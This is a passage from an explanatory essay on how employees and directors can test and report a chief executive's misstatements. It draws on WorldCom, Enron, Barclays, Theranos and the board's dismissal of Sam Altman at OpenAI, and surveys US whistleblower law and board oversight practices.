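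Murati had left OpenAI and founded a competitor by the time her testimony came out, so she had a possible motive to damage Altman. But she also criticized the board for dismissing him and said the dismissal had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered, "Not always," which is probably milder than what a witness seeking revenge would have said.

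Readers can easily confuse this dispute with an earlier one about GPT-4, which Microsoft released in India before the safety board had approved it. The article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* covers that release. Naming the model, country and date in the entry prevents this confusion.

### WorldCom's ledger

In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom built a much stronger record in about a month. Cynthia Cooper, who ran the internal audit department, normally reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, whose accounts turned out to be false.

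WorldCom paid other phone companies to use their networks. These fees, called line costs, were an ordinary running expense, so accounting rules required WorldCom to subtract them from profit in the quarter it incurred them. Staff under Sullivan instead recorded part of them as capital spending, as if the company had bought equipment. A company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is in use, so recording line costs this way raised the current quarter's profit by nearly the full amount moved.

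Cooper's team came across this in May 2002 while reviewing capital spending. When the auditors asked about amounts that did not match, the finance staff said the difference was "prepaid capacity", a term nobody could define. Gene Morse, one of the auditors, searched the accounting system for the original entries. A ledger records both the account a transfer leaves and the account it enters, so Morse could trace each amount from the equipment accounts back to the line costs. By the end of May he had found a transfer of about $500 million with no supporting paperwork. According to an October 2002 account in the *Wall Street Journal*, he bought a CD burner and copied the data because the team was afraid that someone would destroy it.

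The rest took less than three weeks:

- On June 11, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until after the third quarter. She refused.
- On June 12, Cooper and her colleague Glyn Smith took their findings to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee. They also briefed KPMG, the company's new outside auditor.
- On June 17, Cooper and Smith questioned the people responsible for the entries. Betty Vinson, an accounting manager, said she had made many of them but had no support for them. David Myers, the controller, who ran the accounting department, admitted that he could not justify them either.
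- On June 20, Sullivan defended the entries to the audit committee. The committee gave him the weekend to put his reasoning in writing.
- On June 25, after the committee and the outside auditors had rejected his explanation, WorldCom dismissed him and announced that it had wrongly treated about $3.85 billion as capital spending. About $3.06 billion of this was from 2001 and $797 million from the first quarter of 2002.

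WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. A special committee of its board later found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries from 1999 to 2002.

Sullivan argued in writing that WorldCom had leased the network capacity in expectation of future customers, so it could put off recording the cost until those customers brought in revenue. The committee was right to hear this innocent explanation before acting. It also had the accounting entries and could ask accountants whether the rules allowed the delay.

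Unlike Sutskever, Cooper had a staff, authority to inspect the accounts and a subject that leaves precise records. When a chief executive tells two colleagues different things in conversation, there is no ledger to check. But asking the people named in a record what they did and why takes no special authority. Cooper and Smith asked Vinson and Myers these questions within a week of going to the audit committee, while Sutskever never asked Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon.

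The ledger proved that the entries were false, and the staff's answers pointed to Sullivan, but the ledger did not show how much Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive until that April, had known. To establish what Ebbers knew, prosecutors later relied heavily on testimony from Sullivan, who had pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Ebbers in 2005.

### Copying and keeping documents

Morse copied the accounting data as part of his job. An employee who copies files from outside their own work may break a confidentiality agreement, and American courts look closely at how much the person took and why. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled for a company whose employee had copied about 11 gigabytes of files shortly before she lost her job. She said she was gathering evidence of fraud against the government, but the court found that she had taken far more than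 she could justify. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court restored a jury verdict for a human resources executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages and given them to the lawyers in her discrimination case. The court also held that the company could lawfully have fired her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyer's use of one in the case.

Writing down where a document is kept is usually safer than copying it. For example, the entry about the customer's renewal points to an email in the sales system, which a director or an investigator with authority can retrieve. Someone who fears that a document will vanish should consult their own lawyer before copying it, and then copy only what is relevant to the concern. Recording conversations is also risky. Federal law lets one participant record without telling the others, but California generally requires everyone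 in a confidential conversation to consent to the recording.

US law gives more protection to people who go to the authorities. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, nobody may take "any action to impede" a person from contacting the agency directly about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, which had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from contacting the agency. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or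 other violation.

Rule 21F-17 covers private companies as well as listed ones, because both can mislead investors. It does not cover reports to journalists or complaints unrelated to securities law, and it has an exception for some confidential communications with lawyers. It also does not settle whether an employee may take documents, which courts mostly decide case by case.

Deleting records can do more harm than their contents would have done. Anyone who destroys or conceals a document to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. In a civil case, both sides must preserve relevant material once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a judge finds that one side destroyed electronic messages to keep them from the other, the judge can tell the jury to assume the messages were unfavorable to the side that destroyed them.

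Wanting secrecy can look like guilt even when it is lawful. In October 2026 OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with an outside researcher (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had never shared its confidential information with outsiders, and both sides have less evidence for their accounts because the messages are gone.

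Sutskever's use of an expiring link for his memo created a similar problem. A director who wanted to compare the memo with what a witness said a week later might no longer have had the text. Lawyers kept copies, but in 2025 Musk's side was still complaining that it had not received a similar memo Sutskever had written about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had never asked for it. Sutskever could have limited the risk of leaks by giving one numbered copy to the directors' own lawyer, who could have kept it and let each director read it.

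### When small items add up

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). Courts have long accepted that a series of events can prove something that no single event does. In 1915 a London jury convicted George Joseph Smith of murdering Bessie Mundy, his bigamous wife, who had drowned in her bath. A doctor had put her death down to an epileptic fit. The prosecution showed that two more of Smith's brides had later drowned in their baths and that he had stood to gain financially each time, which made it implausible that all three deaths were accidents.

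Repetition makes an innocent explanation less plausible. At WorldCom, a single transfer of line costs could have been an accountant's mistake. But the transfers continued for five quarters in a row, and honest mistakes would not have kept reported line costs at the ratio management wanted, about 42% of revenue, when the true figure was often above 50%.

A director can test a chief executive's misstatements in a similar way. If honest errors were equally likely to make the chief executive look better or worse, the chance of eight flattering errors in a row would be 1 in 256. But an optimist's honest errors will also lean toward good news, so the director should concentrate on cases in which someone had already given the chief executive the correct information. Eight flattering misstatements in such cases would be very hard to explain as optimism.

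As the earlier probability example showed, the argument fails if the items share a source. Many of the items in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who supplied most of the screenshots and several of the stories.

Other directors had evidence that did not depend on Murati. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner from the board, though he told the jury in that lawsuit that it should believe him. McCauley knew what she had wanted, so she needed only the other director's account of what Altman had said. If that director confirmed the conversation, the incident would strengthen the case for a pattern more than several further screenshots from Murati would.

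Weak items can also make strong ones less credible. In 2025, Sutskever's questioner went through the memo section by section, asking whether he had called anyone about each one. Each "no" made the next section look less reliable, so she did not have to disprove the memo's main charge. A person preparing a record like this should open with the few incidents that would be worrying on their own, each with a firsthand source and an answer from the person who could contradict it. Rumors and secondhand reports belong in a separate list of leads, with the name of the person to ask beside each one.

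## Choosing whom to tell

An employee with a reliable record of a chief executive's misstatements still has to choose whom to show it to. Compliance staff use the term "escalation" for taking a concern to someone with more power to act on it. Employees usually tell their own manager first, but this works less well when the concern is about the chief executive, because every manager ultimately answers to that person. The best recipient is usually someone who can check the facts without the chief executive's permission.

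### The channels compared

The table describes the choices of an employee at a company listed on a US stock exchange. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern.

| Channel | Who controls it | How the chief executive may find out | Protection | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, who answers to more senior executives | The manager asks a superior for guidance | Section 806 | The facts are unclear and the manager may know an innocent explanation |
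| General counsel | The general counsel, who usually reports to the chief executive | The general counsel asks for the chief executive's side | Section 806 | Someone may have broken the law, and the general counsel had no part in it |
| Internal audit | The audit committee, though often the finance chief from day to day | Auditors request records or question staff | Section 806 | Company records could settle the matter |
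| Hotline | An outside firm takes the report, and the company decides who reads it | An executive receives the report or a summary of it | Section 806, and often anonymity | The written policy sends reports about the chief executive to directors |
| Audit committee | Independent directors | Executives attend the meeting or open the committee's mail | Probably section 806 | The concern involves the accounts or a senior executive |
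| Independent director | That director | The director raises it with the chief executive | Probably section 806 | The concern falls outside accounting, or the committee seems too close to management |
| Regulator | A government agency | The agency requests documents or sends inspectors | Section 806 for federal agencies, and more for reports to the SEC | The board has failed to act, or waiting would endanger people or evidence |
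| Press | Reporters and editors | A reporter asks the company for comment | None under section 806 | The public is at risk and the other channels have failed |

The general counsel represents the company, not the employee, and may have to pass on whatever an employee says. Employees can easily overestimate how private these conversations are. Someone who wants confidential advice needs their own lawyer.

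The outside firm that runs a hotline forwards each report to whomever the company has chosen, often the compliance department, so the hotline's independence depends on that choice. A good policy sends any report naming the chief executive straight to the chair of the audit committee. Employees are safer checking the written policy for this rule than asking the compliance department, because asking who reads complaints about the chief executive may reveal that they are considering making one.

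Anonymity makes a report harder to investigate, although many hotlines let investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. It is also easy to lose. If only three people attended a meeting, a report that quotes from it narrows the possible reporters to those who were there.

The order in which an employee uses the channels matters because some steps are hard to reverse. A director can look into a concern quietly and drop it if there is an innocent explanation, which is no longer possible once a newspaper has published the story. But an internal report may give the chief executive time to destroy records, which can justify going to a regulator first.

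### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom disclosed its false accounts. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. It also lets the committee hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The SEC implemented the section through a rule on audit committees.

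Neither the Act nor the rules prescribe what a committee must do with a complaint (Law Journal Newsletters, *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives*, 2005). The required procedures cover only complaints about accounting and auditing. If a chief executive falsely claims that the lawyers have cleared a launch, an employee can report it through the hotline only if the company has chosen to accept other kinds of complaints.

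Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directed the SEC to make lawyers report misconduct up to the board. Under the resulting rule, a lawyer who represents a listed company before the SEC and finds evidence of a material violation must tell the general counsel, or both the general counsel and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must tell the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes it would be futile to tell the general counsel and the chief executive can go directly to the directors. A material breach of fiduciary duty counts as a violation, so the rule can apply when a chief executive deceives the board about something important. The rule also allows, but does not require, the lawyer to tell the SEC in some circumstances.

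Section 806 protects an employee who reports conduct that they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule. The employee does not have to be right. According to the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page of the federal workplace safety agency that handles these complaints, the report must go to one of the following:

- a federal regulator or law enforcement agency
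- a member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate misconduct

An independent director on the audit committee probably fits the last group, although the section does not mention directors. It does not mention journalists either, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

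An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can take the case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days of the complaint. An employee who wins can get their job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. The company cannot use an arbitration clause in the employment contract to keep the case out of court. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee must prove that their report contributed to the employer's action against them, but not that the employer intended to retaliate.

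The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles people who suffer retaliation for reporting to the SEC to double back pay. When a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who made it can also receive 10% to 30% of the total. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only inside the company, which gives employees a reason to contact the SEC early. The SEC partly offsets this in its award program. If employees report internally first and then contact the agency within 120 days, it treats them as having reported to it on the date of their internal report.

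These laws leave large gaps. Section 806 mostly covers listed companies and their contractors, so it offers little protection to the staff of a private startup or a nonprofit. It is also limited to fraud and securities violations, and a chief executive can mislead the board about a safety test without clearly committing either. Newer state laws on AI partly fill this second gap for some employees.

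### How often reporters suffer, and why others stay silent

Estimates of how often people suffer retaliation vary widely. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey*, 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had then faced reprisals or threats. The 82% figure from Dyck and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers named employees who exposed large corporate frauds.

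These figures describe different groups, and all rely on the accounts of the people who reported concerns. Retaliation can mean anything from dismissal to exclusion from meetings, so a survey that asks about more kinds will find more of it. None of the figures isolates complaints about a chief executive, who has more power to retaliate than anyone else in the company.

The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of retaliation complaints under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, though others settled. The law has since become somewhat more favorable to employees, but for anyone deciding whether to report, section 806 offers a possible claim for compensation later and can't be relied on to prevent retaliation.

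Fear of punishment only partly explains why people keep quiet. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. About a quarter thought speaking up would be useless, and slightly fewer feared retaliation. The sample was small and mostly young, so the percentages are rough. But the much larger survey of federal employees similarly found that people cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves.

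Many employees also follow unwritten rules about how to treat a boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) that people often believe they should not go over their manager's head, embarrass the manager in public or raise a problem without solid data. These rules are reasonable in ordinary office life, but they become a problem when the concern is about the boss, because someone has to go over the boss's head, often before the data are complete.

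### Do busy hotlines prevent trouble?

If silence is common, a company may receive few complaints because its employees are afraid, not because its executives are honest. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested this idea on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500. Stubben and Welch examined how much information the reports contained, how thoroughly and quickly managers reviewed them, and what the reviews concluded.

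Companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary of the study by U4, an anti-corruption research center. In a 2018 article on an earlier version of the study, Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of the others do.

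In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. This is plausible, because an employee whose harassment complaint gets a prompt response has less reason to sue.

However, the reports may not have caused the drop in lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, in which case a poorly run company would gain little from promoting its hotline. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and past performance, but managers' honesty is much harder to measure. The companies had also all bought a reporting system from the same vendor, so the figures compare busy hotlines with quiet ones and do not cover companies without a hotline.

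A better test would use a change in reporting that managers did not choose. According to U4, a European Union directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels. Researchers could compare companies just above and below that size, but this would measure the effect of having a channel, which employees may not trust enough to use.

The study helps only indirectly with doubts about a chief executive. Most hotline reports are about personnel matters, and a company may handle thousands of those well but send the one complaint about its chief executive to the wrong person. A board can therefore safely conclude very little from a quiet hotline. Directors can ask how many reports named senior executives, who first read those reports, and how each case ended.

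### Watkins at Enron

Sherron Watkins, an accountant and vice president at Enron, took her concerns to the chief executive. In June 2001 she began working for Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, and found a problem with entities called the Raptors. They were supposed to cover Enron's losses on certain investments, but they depended on Enron's own shares to pay. According to her testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), as the investments and the shares both fell, the Raptors came to owe Enron more than $700 million that no outsider would cover. Enron had nevertheless used the arrangement to offset $500 million of losses in its 2000 accounts.

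Watkins did not confront Fastow or Jeffrey Skilling, then the chief executive, because she thought it would be a "job terminating move" and achieve nothing. When Skilling suddenly resigned on August 14, she sent an anonymous letter to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, who was returning as chief executive. She then showed it to Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, and to Rex Rogers, a senior company lawyer. Rogers asked how she could possibly be right when the auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins had both approved the structures.

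She met Lay on August 22, gave him five memos and asked for a transfer away from Fastow. She also asked him not to use Vinson & Elkins to investigate, because the firm had approved many of Enron's deals with LJM, the Fastow partnerships behind the Raptors. Enron chose the firm anyway, without involving the audit committee.

The firm's report of October 15, reproduced in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002), shows how narrow the inquiry was. The lawyers had agreed with Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, not to second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyze every transaction or conduct a full search for evidence. They interviewed nine people at Enron, including Watkins and Fastow, and two Andersen partners, but nobody who had left Enron. They then went back to Fastow, the Andersen partners and Enron's chief accounting officer to confirm what they had learned. They concluded that the facts did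 not warrant a wider investigation, though they warned of "a serious risk of adverse publicity and litigation".

Max Hendrick, one of the lawyers, defended the work at the 2006 trial of Lay and Skilling. He said that outsiders would have needed more time to learn the issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron’s Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says*. He also testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip, Graczyk reported in *Outside law firm probed complaints*. He had a point about two of them, because Watkins admitted to the firm that she had only heard rumors of a secret promise that LJM would never lose money and of a large cash fee.

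But her main argument about the Raptors did not depend on rumors. An independent accountant could have tested it against Enron's own papers, but Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to hire one. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than two months after the report. A special committee of Enron's board later supported her analysis and found that the law firm should have been a "more objective and more critical voice" on Enron's disclosures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight*.

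Two days after Watkins met with Lay, Vinson & Elkins lawyer Jordan (2001) advised Enron in *Confidential Employee Matter* that Texas law did not then protect corporate whistleblowers. He also recommended giving her a comparable job, keeping her report confidential and warning the people she had implicated not to mistreat her. This was fairly decent advice, but within a week, by August 30, Fastow knew that Watkins had written the letter. Olson told her that Fastow wanted to fire her and seize her computer. Olson let her move her files to a new laptop before handing over the old one, and Watkins kept a job at Enron.

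Watkins believed that Skilling and Fastow had duped Lay. In 2006 a jury convicted Lay of fraud and conspiracy, but he died before sentencing and the judge vacated the conviction. If the jury was right, Watkins had reported the fraud to one of the people responsible.

The audit committee would probably have been a better choice, if she could have reached its members alone. Enron's *Minutes Meeting of the Audit and Compliance Committee* (2001) list Lay, Derrick and the chief accounting officer among those at the October 8 meeting. A committee that wants to hear doubts about executives has to meet without them for at least part of the time.

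### The anonymous letters at Barclays

Writing to the board may not keep a report from the chief executive. On June 21, 2016, a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter from a "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a shareholder. The writer criticized the hiring of a senior executive and how Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. The writer had copied in other directors but not Staley. But by June 23 Staley had the letter, and colleagues had asked him to address the board about it, according to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority.

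A second letter, apparently from employees, reached the bank's New York office the next day. On June 28 Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the first one. Senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him on June 29 not to try to identify the author, and he agreed.

On July 8, compliance staff told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the bank no longer considered the letter a whistleblower's report, and on July 11 he told the security team he had clearance to continue. The team's contacts in the US traced when and where the writer had bought the postage and what it cost, but could not get video of the purchase. The search ended in August without identifying the writer.

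The PRA accepted that Staley had misunderstood. It found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had been dishonest. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarizes a less forgiving account from New York's financial regulator. In that account, the head of the whistleblowing team told Staley directly that the letters were protected and that he should not look for their authors. Staley resumed the search three days later. Someone on the bank's side also told a US postal inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank". Compliance staff made no written record of their warnings, which makes it hard to test whether Staley misunderstood them.

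The two UK regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 in May 2018, and Barclays took back £500,000 of his bonus. New York fined the bank $15 million that December, as Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018) reported. Staley apologized and kept his job. (The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, confirms a later ban from senior finance roles, which followed a separate case about his statements on Jeffrey Epstein.)

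Barclays had a specialist whistleblowing team and a written ban on unmasking anonymous reporters unless that team found their claims false and malicious. Neither stopped Staley, the chief executive, because he could give orders to the security department. The board learned of the search only in early 2017, when an employee raised concerns about the bank's whistleblowing procedures, according to a company statement republished by Mondo Visione. Staley also received the whistleblowing team's monthly report for June, which briefly described the cases about the two letters.

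The writer's disguise also put their protection in doubt. The FCA notes that the bank's policy at the time covered only employees, and Staley initially thought it didn't apply because the letter seemed to come from a shareholder. New UK rules that September extended protection to anyone who reports a concern. Barclays closed its inquiry into the letters without substantiating the allegations, but the regulators still penalized the search for the writer. If writers lost their anonymity whenever an inquiry failed to confirm their claims, few people would report anything they could not already prove.

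### Shultz and Cheung at Theranos

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung were recent graduates working at Theranos, a startup that claimed its devices could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. Both saw the devices fail quality checks. In April 2014 Shultz emailed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, to complain that the company had ignored such failures and manipulated its research data. Holmes passed the email to Sunny Balwani, the company's president, who replied scornfully, and Shultz quit. Cheung also raised her concerns with Balwani and resigned soon afterward.

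Tyler Shultz had unusual access to the board because his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was a director. He and Cheung both explained the problem to the elder Shultz, who continued to believe Holmes. The elder Shultz had no laboratory experience and no independent test results to help him choose between two junior employees and a founder he admired.

A regulator could inspect the laboratory. Shultz had already written under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyze samples to show that their results are accurate. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. CMS inspected the company's California laboratory that fall and, in a later letter, described the inspection as partly a "complaint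 survey".

In January 2016 the agency found that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety", Fortune (2016) reported. In March it proposed revoking the laboratory's license and banning Holmes and Balwani from the blood-testing business for at least two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal health regulators seek to revoke license of Theranos blood-testing lab* (2016). The agency imposed those penalties in July. In a statement on the inspection, Theranos stressed that the agency had made no finding on the allegation that the company had cheated in proficiency testing. That was a fair point, but the inspectors' other findings were enough for the agency to act. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

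Shultz and Cheung also spoke to John Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter whose first article on Theranos appeared in October 2015. Before it came out, the company's lawyers had accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets, and he and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening her with a lawsuit. Section 806 would have been little use to either of them because Theranos was a private company, they had already left, and they were threatened with lawsuits rather than dismissal.

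Cheung's complaint succeeded because an agency already had the right to inspect what she was worried about. Similar agencies inspect blood tests, bank accounts and aircraft. An employee who finds that the chief executive tells colleagues conflicting things usually has no such agency to write to, and will probably need an independent director who is willing to check.

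## Checking what the chief executive tells the board

A director who is willing to check needs information that the chief executive has not selected or edited. Several ordinary practices supply it, but all of them take time and can make an honest executive feel distrusted, so a board should adopt them before it has any doubts. A request to see the lawyers' advice sounds like an accusation if directors first make it after three years of taking the chief executive's word, but not if they make it before every launch.

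### Information that bypasses the chief executive

**Meetings without executives** are the least demanding practice. The New York Stock Exchange requires the outside directors of listed companies to hold them regularly. Half an hour at the end of each board meeting adds up to about four hours a year, and does little harm to trust if it happens every time. These sessions produce no new facts, but they let directors compare what each has heard.

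**Direct access to senior staff** takes more time. If five independent directors each spend an hour with each of two senior employees every quarter, that is 40 hours a year in total. It also damages trust more. The chief executive may feel undermined, staff may use the conversations to lobby for their own projects, and a director who starts giving instructions leaves people unsure who is in charge. It helps if the chief executive knows the conversations take place but does not choose the employees, attend, or hear afterward who said what.

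Auditors can examine records that directors have no time to read. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's outside auditor. The New York Stock Exchange also requires the committee to meet separately with the outside auditor and with the internal auditors, so both can regularly speak without executives present. But an extra audit can take weeks, and the finance staff will quickly guess that someone is under suspicion. Auditors are also much better at testing accounts than what someone said in a conversation.

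**Written confirmation** from the person said to have approved something is the best check on a false claim of approval. Auditors have long checked bank balances this way. They write to the bank themselves and have it reply directly to them, because a company that handles the letters can forge the reply. In December 2003, Bank of America announced that someone had forged a letter confirming that Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had almost €4 billion in an account there. Parmalat's auditors had relied on the letter and had reportedly let the company handle the mail.

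A board can check a claim that the lawyers have cleared a launch by having the company secretary ask the general counsel directly for a short note on their review. The note takes only a few minutes to read, but the launch may have to wait days for it, since a lawyer who has to sign a note tends to go over the matter again first.

**Minutes** often record what a board decided but not what executives told it. When directors rely on an assurance, the minutes should name the person who gave it and the evidence that person cited: "The chief executive said that the general counsel had cleared the launch in a memo of March 3. The secretary will circulate the memo." Nobody then has to reconstruct the wording from memory later. But executives speak more guardedly when they expect their words to appear in the minutes, which shareholders of Delaware companies can sometimes demand to inspect. Recording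 only the assurances that affect a decision lets executives speak freely in most of the discussion.

No board can check everything, but even a few checks are useful. Suppose a chief executive gives the board 40 checkable assurances in a year and four are false. If directors pick five at random, and checking a false assurance always exposes it, they have a 43% chance of catching at least one. With ten checks, the chance is 70%. Random selection also means directors don't have to explain why they doubted a particular statement. However, they should always check certain assurances, including any that the board will repeat to a regulator.

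### Why directors keep their doubts to themselves

These practices depend on a director asking for them, and directors with doubts often assume that nobody else has any. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where each member of a group privately disagrees with what the group is doing but takes the others' silence for support and stays silent too. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for it in companies with poor results. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies.

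The researchers compared directors' own concerns about the company's strategy with what they thought their colleagues felt. When results were poor, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns. Directors who made this mistake were less likely to speak up, and their companies were more likely to keep the failing strategy. The problem was smaller on boards whose outside directors were friends or had similar backgrounds, presumably because they talked more openly.

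Westphal and Bednar studied doubts about strategy, which directors can voice without accusing anyone. Doubting a chief executive's honesty is more serious, so directors probably keep those doubts to themselves more often, although the survey did not test this.

Directors may also have good reason to fear speaking up. In *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors of large US companies. Directors who had taken part in changes that reduced executives' power, such as dismissing a chief executive or giving the chair's job to someone else, reported more shunning on their other boards. Colleagues left them out of informal meetings, for example, or stopped asking for their opinion. Those who had been shunned were less likely to take part in such changes again.

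The evidence comes from directors' own reports, and a director's abrasiveness might explain both the push for changes and the fewer invitations. The evidence is also old, because the survey dates from 1999, when many directors of large companies sat on several boards together. Chu and Davis (2016) found that companies became less keen on such well-connected directors in the 2000s and that the network linking their boards thinned. A director who challenges a chief executive today is therefore less likely to meet the same people on another board, but still has to face colleagues on the same board.

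A simple remedy is to ask each director privately about any doubts before the board meets. Suppose five of seven independent directors doubt something the chief executive has told them. Each would speak if at least two others seemed to agree, but each guesses that only one does. Nobody speaks, and the five leave the meeting more convinced that few others agree. If the board's outside lawyer had asked all seven beforehand, the directors would have learned that five had doubts.

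Every director should get the same question, such as "Has the chief executive told us anything this year that you doubt, and what is your reason?" Directors answer separately in writing, and the lawyer reports the number of doubters and their reasons without names. The exercise takes each director perhaps 20 minutes, and repeating it every year makes it routine.

Neither study tested this remedy, and it has limits. On a board with three independent directors, everyone will guess who wrote what. Five directors with doubts may also have heard the same story from one employee, which is why they are asked for their reasons. The answers can only give a board grounds to investigate.

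### What OpenAI's directors found

Former OpenAI directors Toner and McCauley have described in some detail how they stopped trusting Altman's word. Both voted to dismiss him in November 2023, so they have a reason to defend that decision. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, gives the fullest account of several episodes.

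OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the company had given the board no warning and the directors had learned of the release on Twitter. At a conference that week, Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection. He said OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and had talked with the board about its release plans.

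Both accounts could be partly right, since a board can discuss release plans in general without hearing about a particular launch. The underlying model had been available to developers for months, and OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. This is the most famous item, but it is probably the weakest when judged by what a reasonable director would have thought significant at the time.

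The claims about safety approvals are more serious. Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's deployment safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved. *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Toner has also said Altman gave directors "inaccurate information" about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions".

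The chief executive may have made an honest mistake. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit, noted that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A chief executive could more easily misunderstand what a disorganized body had approved. Asking for the paperwork was right whether the error was careless or deliberate.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it. According to Hagey, the independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it to the *New York Times* in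 June 2024. The confirmation establishes that the test took place, but not what Altman knew when he met the board. His silence was a failure of candor only if he knew that Microsoft had skipped the review.

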